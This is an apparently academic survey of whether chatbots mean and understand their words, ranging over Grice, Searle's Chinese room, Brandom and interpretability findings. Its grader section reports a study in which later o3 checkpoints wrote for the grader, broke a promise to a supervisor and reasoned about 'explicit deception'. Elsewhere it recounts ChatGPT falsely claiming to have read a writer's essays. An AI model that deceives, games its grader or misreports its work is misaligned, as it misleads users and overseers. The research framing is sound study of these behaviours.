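Stone and Stojnić agree that today's chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but they deny that words need such intentions to have a meaning. Some of their evidence comes from slips of the tongue. A speaker who intends to say "tennis racket" may say "tennis bat", using the word "bat" without intending to. They argue that the word she used depends on which entry in her mental vocabulary became active enough to control her speech, an automatic process that sometimes goes wrong.

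On Stone and Stojnić's account, a word's history connects it with its meaning. "Racket" in the tennis sense goes back through French to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while "racket" meaning noise began in English as an imitation of a sound. A speaker uses one of these words rather than the other if the vocabulary entry they draw on descends from that word's origin. Stone and Stojnić think a language model can meet this condition too. As it learns to predict text, it forms different internal records of "racket" depending on whether words such as "tennis" and "serve" appear nearby.

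They also argue that people who criticise chatbots have to assume that the output means something. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to show a literary agent. It praised an essay that it had not retrieved, and later attributed lines to her that she hadn't written. When she asked whether it was really reading her work, it replied, "I am actually reading them—every word." That was false, and only a sentence with a meaning can be false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that the reply was false only on the meaning Guinzburg gave it. That answer is consistent, but it is a roundabout way to describe a sentence that any English speaker would understand in the same way.

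The two sides' views are more similar than they seem. If Sita unconsciously intends the animal because her concept of it led her to say "bat", then the meaning of her word depends on which internal state produced it. Stone and Stojnić say something very similar about entries in her vocabulary. The disagreement about chatbots is then largely about whether a language model has different internal states for the two kinds of bat, which researchers can examine.

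Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a language model doesn't mean anything by what it says, because the network encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whatever the word means. But this is true only when the text first enters the network. Attention then changes the numbers based on context, so "bat" after "vampire" is encoded differently from "bat" after "cricket".

They also contrast a model with a person who is asked how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. The person remembers facts about the two places, whereas a model, they say, has stored only which tokens tend to occur together. The experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku counts against this. When the model found the capital of the state containing Dallas, its answer depended on first identifying Texas.

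A better argument starts from an imaginary community whose language has the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If their text had the same statistical patterns as English text, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights as one trained on English. So nothing inside the model can determine what its words mean. That seems right, but something similar is true of people. In Putnam's Twin Earth example, only the history of the word "water" determines which liquid people are referring to. If history can settle what people's words mean, it can do the same for a model's words.

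A chatbot's "It's raining" therefore probably means that it's raining. Stone and Stojnić call this "a low bar". They leave aside the harder question of whether a chatbot such as Claude itself means anything by what it says.

### From answering questions to having intentions

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, argue that ChatGPT and similar systems do have intentions, as well as beliefs, desires and knowledge. They start from everyday observations, for example that a chatbot answered a question or made a suggestion. As Millière and Buckner summarise the argument, nobody can answer a question without having some beliefs and intentions, so our reasons for saying that ChatGPT answered are also reasons for saying that it has them. Cappelen and Dever reject any objection that begins from the low-level details of the computation. They call this kind of objection the "Just an X" fallacy,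 since one could equally describe a person as just a collection of cells.

The argument relies heavily on the word "answered". People also say that a calculator gave the wrong answer, without concluding that it has beliefs. Everyday impressions of chatbots have been badly wrong before. In the 1960s, users of Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA felt that they were talking to somebody sympathetic, though the program used simple rules to turn what they typed into questions.

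Cappelen and Dever could reply that a longer conversation soon exposes ELIZA's limits, while ChatGPT can converse at length on almost any subject. But their evidence that ChatGPT has intentions would then be its performance over a long conversation, rather than the fact that people say it answers questions. Stone and Stojnić also complain that *Going Whole Hog* doesn't explain what a chatbot's communicative intentions would consist of.

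Lederman and Mahowald say that, on the interpretationist view described earlier, the evidence depends on how well intentions would explain a system's behaviour. Gravity explains an apple's fall just as simply as a desire to reach the ground would, and it makes more accurate predictions. But when a woman buys a cup of coffee, her desire for coffee explains this far more simply than a description of her cells would. A chatbot that makes up a name for a historical figure and keeps using it consistently seems more like the woman than the apple.

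Lederman and Mahowald argue that anyone who thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that language models have intentions. This is reasonable, but how much more confident depends on how well we can still explain a model's behavior by its intentions when circumstances change. Millière and Buckner report that other philosophers doubt that models have full beliefs partly because the models' answers vary so much with the wording of the prompt. If a model says that a bridge is safe when asked one way and unsafe when asked another, we can't predict much by supposing that it believes the bridge is safe.

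A good explanation of this sort may also fail to establish speaker meaning. Even if GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, that intention is only about a name. A speaker in Grice's sense also has intentions about what the listener will believe and why.

### What in a model could be an intention

Stone and Stojnić give several reasons to doubt that anything inside a chatbot functions as a communicative intention. Post-training rewards particular pieces of text, but not necessarily for getting a particular message across. They imagine a flattering chatbot that has learned to begin its answers with "Yes" whether or not it goes on to agree with the user. Ratings also reflect what raters in general prefer, not what a particular user comes to believe.

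Many philosophers think that an intention differs from a wish because it rules some options out. For instance, someone who has decided to walk to the station stops considering whether to drive. Stone and Stojnić also aren't sure that a chatbot commits itself to anything in this way. Claude 3.5 Haiku's planned rhymes suggest that a model sometimes commits itself. But the commitment was to a word, and someone can plan a rhyme without intending to tell anybody anything.

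Post-training may also give a model goals. Millière and Buckner describe a proposal by the philosopher Patrick Butlin, who counts a system as an agent if it can learn to choose its outputs because they help achieve a goal over several steps. Many systems built on language models arguably qualify. Butlin thinks desires require more, including a connected set of goals that the system has learned, whereas designers specify the goals of most such systems. Where the goals come from matters less for speaker meaning, since a press officer who announces whatever her employer tells her to still means what she says.

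The best candidate for a communicative intention would be information about what the listener will believe or do after reading the reply, if the model chose its words because of that information. Information about who the user is or what she currently wants is not enough. The experiments in teaching and persuasion come closer to showing this, because a model that picks the most useful fact to reveal has to take some account of how the other person will respond. But the models got their aim from the prompt, and a model could do quite well by following a rule such as "reveal what the learner seems to have missed".

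There is even less evidence that models rely on listeners to recognise what they are trying to do. One could test this with a game in which a chatbot has to tell a player which of two doors is safe. In some rounds, the chatbot would be told that the player thinks its messages are random test data. A speaker who relied on recognition would first have to convince the player that the messages were meant for her, perhaps by replying to something she had just typed, whereas a model that only produced the correct description would just name the safe door in every round.

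Even a model that passed the test might have copied what people do in such situations. Researchers could check by editing the model's internal information about what the player thinks, without changing the text. If the model then began trying to convince the player that its messages were real, it would be relying on her to recognize its intention, much as Grice describes.

### Writing for a grader

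During post-training, a program or another model, called a grader, often scores what a language model writes. The grader doesn't act on the model's advice as a user might, but its scores change the model's weights, so the model might learn to write for the grader instead of the user.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in OpenAI's o3. They used four versions of the model saved at different stages of one run of reinforcement learning, training that makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training.

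A grader usually rewards what users and developers want, so a model's answers don't normally show whom it is trying to please. The researchers therefore gave copies of the model conflicting beliefs by training each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, for example, graders preferred double quotation marks in computer code and users preferred single ones, while in another's the preferences were reversed. A model that wrote for users would follow the users' supposed preference in both cases, and one that wrote for graders would follow the graders'.

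The researchers first tried the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, though it did worse with the model trained to please users. They then tested o3 on three features of coding style across 14 sets of tasks. On average, later versions followed the grader more strongly, whether the alternative was the user, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. When the grader wasn't involved, the balance between the other parties changed much less, so the later versions weren't simply becoming more responsive to anything they had read about anyone's preferences.

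Another test was about honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. Some copies of the model had read that the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had read the opposite. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
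|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise less often, probably because they discussed honesty so much. But this doesn't explain why the difference was so much larger in the late version.

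These results are good evidence about the training run that Højmark and colleagues studied, but weaker evidence about a chatbot that advises someone to take an umbrella. The researchers suggest that a model might go by what satisfies users in ordinary conversation and reason about graders only when a task resembles its training. Safety training might also change the result.

Even a model that always wanted a high score could mean what it said. A shop assistant who works on commission may tell a customer that a coat is waterproof only because she wants the money, but she still means that the coat is waterproof. On Grice's account, what a speaker means depends on the effect she intends to produce through the listener's recognition of that intention, not on what she hopes will follow from it. A model that earned its score by informing the user would be like the shop assistant.

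If the score didn't depend on what the user came to believe, the reply would be more like an exam answer, which a student writes to satisfy an examiner. Someone else who reads the answer may learn a lot from it, but the student isn't telling that person anything.

The broken promises are some evidence against the view that such a model has no listener in mind. In one example, which the researchers picked because it was striking, the late version reasoned that it would promise not to use the tool and then use it anyway, and called this "explicit deception". A false promise deceives the supervisor only if he takes it as a promise, so the deception it described depends on the listener recognising what the speaker appears to be doing. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced its behaviour, and one chosen example can't show how common such reasoning is. But the example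 suggests that a model can write for a grader and still aim to make somebody else believe something.

### Who the speaker would be

If a chatbot has communicative intentions, they could belong to several things. One is the trained network, but the same network may be answering thousands of people at once, and its weights contain nothing about the current conversation. Another is the network as it runs in a single conversation. A third is the character that the text portrays, which is normally a helpful assistant but can be someone else, such as a pirate, if the user asks.

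In 2023 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed that we think of a chatbot as playing a role. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot may say it has thought of an object when it hasn't settled on one. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the answer, it may name a different object that also fits its earlier replies. A person who had really thought of an object would name the same one. On this view, the chatbot's intentions belong to a character, like Hamlet's, and nobody actually has them.

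People can mean what they say while playing a role. An actor who says "It's raining" on stage isn't telling the audience about the weather, but a children's entertainer dressed as a pirate may mean it when he uses his pirate voice to tell the children where the toilets are. His directions depend on where the toilets are and what the children need to know, and the role affects only how he puts it. Likewise, a chatbot playing a pirate may take its weather report from the same forecast it used before taking on the role.

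The distinction between a role and the system playing it helps explain some odd statements. ChatGPT told Guinzburg that it would judge her essays by reading them, as an editor or agent would. That answer would make sense coming from a human editor, the character ChatGPT was playing. But Guinzburg was asking about the system she was using, and the answer misled her.

The game of twenty questions shows that a chatbot's words can express a decision it hasn't made, but this isn't always so. Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes chose a rhyme in advance, and a model that reasons in writing before it replies can choose an object in that reasoning and stick to it. The network running in one conversation is the best candidate for the speaker, because this is where information about the user and any aims the model has can affect the reply.

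### Answering for what one says

To assert something is to put it forward as true, and many philosophers think this involves more than uttering a meaningful sentence. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers the objection that chatbots can't assert anything because assertion requires deciding what to say, or at least intending to say it. It replies that we could call what chatbots do "quasi-assertion" instead. The new name wouldn't show that chatbots communicate differently from people, so we would still have to find out how quasi-assertion differs from human assertion.

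The philosopher Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that using language means acting, that acting requires intentions, and that only autonomous organisms can have intentions. If he is right, evidence about a model's plans or its picture of the listener can't show that it asserts anything unless it also shows that the model is more than a mechanism. An interpretationist would reject this requirement, because interpretationism doesn't depend on what kind of thing a system is.

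Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find good arguments on both sides and propose a middle category, proto-assertion. They arrive at it by thinking about how assertion develops. For comparison, a two-year-old who says "Doggy gone" can tell her parents something useful before anyone would expect her to defend it or apologise for being wrong.

Accountability is a separate matter from meaning. Bender and colleagues worry that a model's text can enter a conversation without anyone being accountable for it, and they think accountability affects what words mean as well as whether we can trust them. But someone who pushes an anonymous note saying "Your roof is leaking" through a neighbour's door means what the note says, even if nobody finds out who wrote it.

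The writer of the note could still answer for it if the neighbour found her. She could explain how she knew about the leak, and withdraw her statement if she had looked at the wrong house. This ability seems closer to what assertion requires than legal responsibility does, and researchers can test a chatbot for it. A chatbot that could answer for its statements would keep to a correct one when a user objected without giving a reason, and withdraw a false one when the user produced evidence.

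Chatbots have often done badly at this. Stone and Stojnić cite research showing that many of them give up correct answers when a user challenges them. ChatGPT eventually admitted to Guinzburg that it had not read all her essays, and said that it owed her "a full, honest response". It then claimed that it could usually read articles on the website Medium, falsely implying that it had read the ones she had sent from there. ChatGPT sounded as if it was taking responsibility, but its apology was no more reliable than the claims it was meant to correct.

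That conversation took place in 2025, and newer chatbots may do better. Suppose a chatbot says "It's raining, take an umbrella," and the user replies that the sky looks clear. The chatbot would be answering for its statement if it looked up the weather again, told her where the report came from, and kept or withdrew its advice based on what it found, but not if it apologised and agreed with her at once.

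## Whether this amounts to understanding

Two people can agree about everything a chatbot does when it prints "It's raining, take an umbrella" and still disagree about whether it understands the sentence, because they have different ideas of what understanding is. Some think no computer could understand anything just by running a program. Others think understanding means drawing the right conclusions or having the right kind of internal mechanism, in which case a model may understand some things and not others.

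### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle responded to programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but readers know that he didn't. A program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale could answer questions like this, using stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Searle accepted the use of such programs to study the mind, but he objected to the claim that a computer running one literally understands the story.

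He imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and might not even be able to tell it from Japanese.

1. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first.
2. They give him a third batch, with more English rules that tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back.
3. Unknown to him, they call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the rules a program and the symbols he hands back answers.
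4. He becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.
5. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

Searle concludes that running a program can't be enough for understanding, since he runs the program and understands nothing. He thinks the same is true of any program, because its rules are formal, meaning they identify symbols only by their shapes, and a person could follow any such rules without learning what the symbols mean.

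To run a language model in the room, he would do arithmetic instead of following rules about scripts and stories. A model with 8 billion weights needs roughly 16 billion multiplications and additions per token. At one operation per second, he would spend about 500 years on each token and 4,000 years on the umbrella sentence, and he still wouldn't know that the sentence was about rain.

Some critics think the Chinese Room argument seems convincing because the room is so slow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a comparison by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. Someone waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and wrongly concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The magnet does produce waves, but they are far too slow to see. Slowness alone can't stop the room from understanding, though, because if other beings thought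 a thousand times faster than we do, that wouldn't show that we understand nothing. The magnet better illustrates that our impressions are a poor guide to what a huge and unfamiliar process can produce.

### Who might understand the Chinese

One response to Searle, the systems reply, is that he is only part of a system, like the processor in a computer. The whole system, which also includes the rules, the stored symbols and the scratch paper, may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answers that if he memorised everything and did the calculations in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. He also argues that the systems reply would attribute understanding to things that nobody thinks have it, such as stomachs, which can also be described as processing information.

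In his answer, Searle assumes that if he doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does, but this doesn't follow. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains solve equations that let us catch a cricket ball, though few of us could solve those equations ourselves.

A related reply is that running the program might create a second mind. Suppose the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers won't describe Searle, because his height and breakfast play no part in producing them. The philosopher David Cole argues that if anyone understands the questions, it is somebody else, whose beliefs come from the program. We then couldn't tell from Searle's ignorance of Chinese whether this other person understands it.

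The systems reply is probably the most serious objection to Searle's Chinese room argument. According to this reply, the whole system understands Chinese even if the man in the room doesn't, but that doesn't show that a second mind exists. Fluent answers don't show it either, since a chatbot can describe a breakfast that nobody ate. Searle complains that the reply simply insists that the system must understand, and he has a point. The thought experiment doesn't settle the question either way without an independent account of what understanding is.

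Supporters of what Searle calls the robot reply accept that a computer shut in a room couldn't understand Chinese, but think that one controlling a robot could, because it would see things and act on them. Searle answers by imagining himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from a camera, and some of those he hands back move the robot's legs. He doesn't know this, so to him they are only more symbols. He would presumably say the same about today's models that accept photographs, since a photograph also enters the network as numbers.

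The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that even if a man shuffling symbols is the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world, another kind might be right. This seems right, because what a word refers to can depend on connections that the speaker knows nothing about, as many philosophers since Putnam have argued. The man's symbols could therefore refer to something even though he can't tell where they come from.

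Searle accepts that a machine can understand, since he thinks we are machines ourselves, and he allows that beings with a different chemistry might understand too. But he argues that they would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and that a program can't supply these because the same program could run on water pipes. Even a program that simulated every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain would, he says, copy only the pattern of its activity. He compares this with a simulated rainstorm, which doesn't leave anyone wet. But a simulated addition still produces a real sum, so Searle needs a reason to think that understanding is more like rain than like addition.

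The psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn challenged Searle's view by imagining that surgeons replaced the mother's brain cells one at a time with chips that responded to signals exactly as the cells had. She would still tell her son to take his umbrella, but if Searle is right, at some point she would stop meaning anything by it. Nobody could notice the change, and she would still insist that nothing had changed.

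### Whether evidence from inside a model counts

None of the evidence about language models' internal states could refute Searle on his own terms, because the man in the room could calculate everything researchers have found in these networks. He could even carry out a steering experiment. If a note told him to add 3 to a certain row of numbers, the answer might change from "umbrella" to "raincoat" without his knowing that either word had come up. Finding no sign of any representation in a model wouldn't help Searle's argument either, since it is supposed to apply to every program.

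The evidence does bear on Searle's description of the program. He says the part of him that handles Chinese knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed by "squoggle-squoggle". This is accurate for a program that tracks which word follows which, but a poor description of a network that identifies Texas as an intermediate step between Dallas and Austin. Much of the argument's appeal comes from imagining the first kind of program. The experiments matter a great deal to someone who doesn't accept that the whole system lacks understanding just because the man does, since they help show what the system is doing.

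Searle's view has different consequences for parrots than for language models. He thinks we reasonably credit dogs and monkeys with mental states because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and they are made of much the same stuff as we are. Both reasons apply to parrots, so a parrot can really want a nut or fear a hawk. It doesn't follow that a parrot understands "It's raining" when it says it, since the man in Searle's Chinese room also has a mind and still doesn't understand the Chinese he produces.

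### Original and derived intentionality

Searle's distinction between original and derived intentionality also separates the parrot from the chatbot. The mother's belief that it's raining is about the rain without anyone having to interpret it, so it has original intentionality. A sentence on paper is about the rain only because people use and read it that way, so its intentionality is derived. Searle thinks that when we say an automatic door "knows" when to open, we are only extending our own purposes to our tools. In his view, any intentionality a computer seems to have is in the minds of the people who program and use it.

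On this view, a parrot's wish for a nut has original intentionality, but when the bird mimics "It's raining", any connection between its words and rain comes from people. The same is true of all of a language model's output and internal states.

Daniel Dennett denied that anything has original intentionality in this sense. He imagined a drinks machine built to accept American quarters and then moved to Panama, where people use it to accept a local coin of the same size and weight. The state that used to register quarters now registers the local coin. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so what the state is about depends on what the machine is for. Dennett thought our own states get their purposes in a similar way, because natural selection shaped our brains. Our intentionality would then be derived too, although natural selection, unlike an engineer, has no intentions.

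One can also reject Searle's conclusion while keeping the distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Alan Turing, which is still of Turing even if everyone who sees it takes it for somebody else. What it is about depends on how it came to exist, not on how people interpret it. Fred Dretske thought a state also needs the right history, through natural selection or learning. On his view, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a person, created by lightning in a swamp, would have no beliefs at first because it had no such history. This requirement rules out most machines, but apparently not one that acquires its states by learning.

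A language model is a difficult case for Searle's claim that the programmers supply the meaning. The programmers decide what the tokens stand for, but nobody assigned a meaning to the internal feature for Texas. Training produced it, and researchers had to find out what it responded to. They could have mistaken a feature that responds to cowboys for one that responds to Texas, so what a feature carries information about isn't simply up to them. A sceptic can still say that carrying information falls short of intentionality, but then has to explain what is missing without appealing to the programmers.

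### Whether understanding has to be conscious

Searle thinks consciousness is part of what is missing, because he holds that any state with original intentionality must at least be capable of becoming conscious. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who has defended the Chinese room argument for decades, argues that even a robot whose symbols were connected to the world would lack the *feeling* of understanding.

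Hearing a sentence feels different when one knows the language. But being conscious is not enough for understanding, since the man in the Chinese room is conscious and doesn't understand Chinese, and a parrot is very probably conscious too. If understanding requires consciousness, a parrot probably meets that condition for understanding its words but fails others, and a language model could understand only if it is conscious. There is no agreed way to find out whether it is.

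It is also doubtful that the feeling is necessary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is asked for the sum of 5 and 7 and correctly says 12, but whose conscious experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. It is hard to say that she misunderstood the question when everything she did fitted it. The feeling also misleads people in ordinary life. A student can read a page about inflation, feel that she has followed it, and then be unable to answer any questions about it.

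Another problem arises if two speakers could use language equally well in every situation but only one was conscious. Evolution couldn't have favoured the conscious one for understanding better, because the difference would never have shown. We also could never tell which of our friends understood us.

It is reasonable to think that understanding requires consciousness in the background, though not a special feeling for each sentence. But even if chatbots were conscious, we would still have to ask whether they understood the word "umbrella", as we do with parrots. Consciousness may matter more for whether a chatbot can be harmed or deceived than for whether its reply shows that it understood the question.

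### Brandom's parrot

Some philosophers explain the difference between a parrot and a speaker without mentioning consciousness. Robert Brandom, developing an idea of Wilfrid Sellars, imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever someone shows it something red. The bird may be as reliable as any person, but this is little evidence of understanding, since iron also responds reliably to rain by rusting. Someone who understands "red" knows that red things are coloured and not green, and that scarlet things are red. The parrot knows none of this, and saying "That's red" gives it no reason to say or reject anything else, so Brandom concludes that it has not applied a concept.

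*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) places Sellars and Brandom in the inferentialist tradition, which explains grasping a concept by the inferences that connect it with others. Alex partly meets this standard. He could answer that a green triangle and a blue one differed in "colour", so he had connected his words for particular colours with a word for the whole group, which the imaginary parrot could not do.

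A language model trained only on text is almost the reverse of Brandom's parrot, since it can draw the inferences but has never responded to anything red. It may have read that scarlet is a shade of red, so a fairer test uses a word that nobody has written before. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a "dorvel" is a kind of scarlet umbrella, then asks whether a dorvel could be green and whether one would be useful on the way to the station. Chatbots handle questions like these easily. A model that answers "no" to the first and "yes, if it's raining" to the second can't have read those answers in its training text.

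A harder test is whether the model can take back an inference. A speaker who understands "red" knows which of their other statements depend on it. If the user adds that she photographed the umbrella under a red lamp, the model should stop relying on the colour in the photograph and withdraw anything it concluded from that colour, but keep its conclusion that the umbrella will keep her dry.

Millière and Buckner raise an objection that such tests may not answer. Inferences have rules, so someone who says a thing is red *ought* to accept that it is coloured, whether or not she does. Millière and Buckner think it is unclear whether the correlations a model learns amount to following such rules or only simulate it. If a machine merely tends to print "coloured" after "red", it breaks no rule of its own when it prints something else.

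### Being committed to what one says

Brandom thinks the rules come from how people treat one another. On his view, asserting something commits the speaker to accepting what follows from it and being ready to give reasons for it. Other speakers keep track of who is committed to what, like people keeping score in a game.

In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, a lecture at the University of Washington, Bender (2026) gives an example of how exact this scorekeeping can be. A woman wonders aloud whether she should take her umbrella and asks her friend if it's raining. He says yes. She concludes that he thinks she should take it, and he replies that he didn't say that. He is right, because he committed himself only to the claim that it was raining, and she inferred the advice herself.

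A user can keep score of a chatbot in the same way. If it says that it's raining and later that the pavements are dry, she can point out the conflict and ask it to withdraw one statement. Beckmann and Queloz report that, for some philosophers, a speaker only has to be open to correction by others for its use of a concept to count as correct or incorrect. Language models plausibly meet this condition, both in training and in use.

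But being open to correction shows only a weak commitment to a statement. A committed speaker should also avoid contradicting it when nobody is checking. When the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy put the question to ChatGPT in 2024, it answered that it understood English words. Minutes later, when asked about Searle's argument, it answered that it didn't truly understand meaning, and it didn't detect the contradiction. A newer model might well detect it. The example also shows that we learn little by asking a chatbot whether it understands, since an answer it reverses so easily is no evidence about its abilities.

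Commitments also normally outlast a conversation. A person who tells one neighbour that a bridge is safe and another that it isn't will have to give up one of the claims if the neighbours meet. A chatbot can make both claims in separate conversations, and it can't reconcile them if neither conversation has access to the other. If the speaker is the network as it runs in one conversation, its commitments last only as long as that conversation, unless the developers give it a memory. The philosopher John Haugeland thought that genuine intelligence requires much more, a capacity for commitment in how one lives, which current chatbots don't obviously have.

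The main problem with Brandom's account is that it may be too strict about beginners. A toddler who fetches the red cup when asked seems to understand something by "red" before she can say that red things are coloured. An inferentialist can reply that she has begun to grasp the concept and will grasp it better once she learns more of its connections to other concepts. But then understanding comes in degrees, and a parrot like Alex may have a little of it.

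### Understanding that one can test

In *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2022) argues that statistics do amount to understanding "in any falsifiable sense", meaning any sense that a test could show to be wrong. He objects to the idea that a system could pass every test and still not really understand, and thinks we should stop talking about fake understanding until someone can say how to tell it from the real kind.

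His evidence comes from conversations with LaMDA, a Google chatbot. He told it that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and asked what broke. LaMDA said the bottle. When he said that he had dropped a violin on a bowling ball, LaMDA said the violin. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so the answer depends on which things are fragile. As far as he knew, nobody had described these accidents on the web.

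Agüera y Arcas acknowledges that not everything LaMDA said was well founded. Its trainers had rewarded sensible and specific answers to questions such as "What is your favourite island?", although it had never been to one. It answered Crete, and gave the same answer when he asked whether it preferred another island. He calls this bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk that is indifferent to the truth. But he points out that keeping it consistent takes some work, and that people also rely on consistency when they decide whom to trust. LaMDA's consistency about Crete is a small example of the kind of commitment Brandom has in mind, even though the preference didn't exist.

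Agüera y Arcas's claim about statistics can't hold for all statistics, because the word-pair program is also statistical and would fail the violin test. He means the statistics that a large network learns, and his evidence is that these networks pass such tests. A parrot that only mimics would fail them, but the parrot Alex passed some much simpler ones.

It also seems premature to give up the idea of fake understanding, because people have detected it before, as they did with the horse Clever Hans. Block's imaginary machine would pass any test of conversation, but anyone who opened it would find a table of stored replies. Claims about mechanisms can therefore be falsified too. So someone can agree that understanding should make a detectable difference and still deny that good conversation is enough to establish understanding.

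### Systems that model people without talking to them

Agüera y Arcas also argues that conversation depends on each party having a model of the other. To stay consistent, a speaker has to consider what the listener will notice, and so needs a model of the listener's model of the speaker. He thinks intelligence is largely social in this way. He writes that LaMDA forms models of us and even of our models of it.

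Experiments on later chatbots support the first part of this, since the chatbots held information about users that affected their replies. There is much less evidence that chatbots represent what users think of them. Even if they do, is that what makes them understand?

Recommender systems are a useful test, because they model people in great detail without conversing. A simple one might describe each viewer and each film with a short list of numbers, learned from what people have watched. To predict how much a viewer will like a film, it multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results. If the viewer's numbers are 0.9 and −0.2 and the film's are 0.8 and 0.1, the prediction is

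$$0.9 \times 0.8 + (-0.2) \times 0.1 = 0.70$$

A film recommendation system uses a detailed model of a viewer to decide what to show her, and may predict her choices better than her friends could. Few people would say that it understands her, and it certainly doesn't understand the films. So a detailed model of a person is not enough for understanding.

Agüera y Arcas could reply that this modelling goes only one way, but viewers model recommenders too. Someone may avoid opening a link from a friend who has just had a baby, because she knows the site would then show her weeks of baby videos. If enough people did this, the system's predictions could adjust to it. One could also build a recommender that explicitly estimated what each viewer thought it was doing. The recommender and its viewers would then model each other, but it still wouldn't understand any sentences.

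Understanding a sentence also doesn't always require mutual modelling. A historian needs some idea of a diary's author to understand the diary, but the author need not have imagined her. Mutual modelling may well be central to conversation, as Agüera y Arcas says. But a recommender lacks any use of words whose content matters to what follows, and Brandom's account describes that lack better than mutual modelling does.

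### Helen Keller and the *Nature* comment

Agüera y Arcas also compares LaMDA's associations with Helen Keller's sense of colour, an argument that has caused offence. Keller, who was blind and deaf, wrote that pink made her think of a baby's cheek and that she knew two kinds of red, one of warm blood and one of hell. She had built up this sense of colour through language, from the experience of others.

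Bender objected to an earlier version of this argument, which he published in a 2021 blog post. She says he cannot show that language models are like people, with inner lives and relationships. In her view, the argument dehumanises deafblind people by comparing them, because of their disability, to something that is plainly not human. In her lecture of 10 February 2026, she said the argument was still in use and cited as an example a comment that Chen and colleagues (not the team that built probes for users' characteristics) had published in *Nature* eight days earlier.

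Keller's case refutes the claim that nobody can have a concept of colour without sight. But it is weaker evidence for understanding in a text-only model than Agüera y Arcas suggests. Keller knew the warmth of blood and the softness of a cheek by touch, so her colour words were connected to her other senses. A model trained only on text has no senses to connect its words to.

The comparison is also unnecessary, because ultraviolet light illustrates the same point about concepts without singling out anyone's disability. Nobody can see ultraviolet light, but people understand the word from what physicists have told them. Bender's moral objection is therefore a good reason to drop the analogy, but it doesn't show that a system without senses can't have concepts.

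Bender argues that chatbots don't understand because communication is a joint activity, in which people use language to convey their intentions and work out each other's. She says nobody designed these machines to make meaning jointly with anyone. That may be true, but training could still have produced the ability to do so. Taking part in a joint activity requires skills such as noticing that a partner has misunderstood. Researchers can observe whether chatbots do this, and the results so far are mixed.

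### Degrees of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts or aspects are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding in language models and look for the mechanism behind each.

The first kind of understanding is conceptual, which connects the different ways one thing can appear. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active for the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the text named it or called it the coloured bridge in San Francisco. The feature also responded to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it. It was most active only for that bridge, so it wasn't a general feature for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model said that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

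The second level is understanding the state of the world, which connects concepts to form facts. When the feature for the bridge is active, later parts of the network can add that the bridge is in San Francisco. This level also includes facts that change, and Beckmann and Queloz count Othello-GPT's record of the board as an example. They add that the model seemed to rely on the record less near the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules worked well enough by then.

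The third level is principled understanding, where a model has found a rule that connects many facts. The paper's best example is a tiny transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113. This is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 55 + 71 wraps round from 126 to 13. At first the network memorised the sums in its training set and failed on all others. After about 10,000 passes through the same sums, it became almost perfect on new ones. Researchers call this sudden change grokking.

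Nanda and colleagues worked out what the network had learned. It treats each number as an angle on a circle and adds the angles, so that the wrapping round happens automatically. To choose an answer $c$ to the sum $a + b$, it gives each candidate a score that is roughly

$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{113}\right)$$

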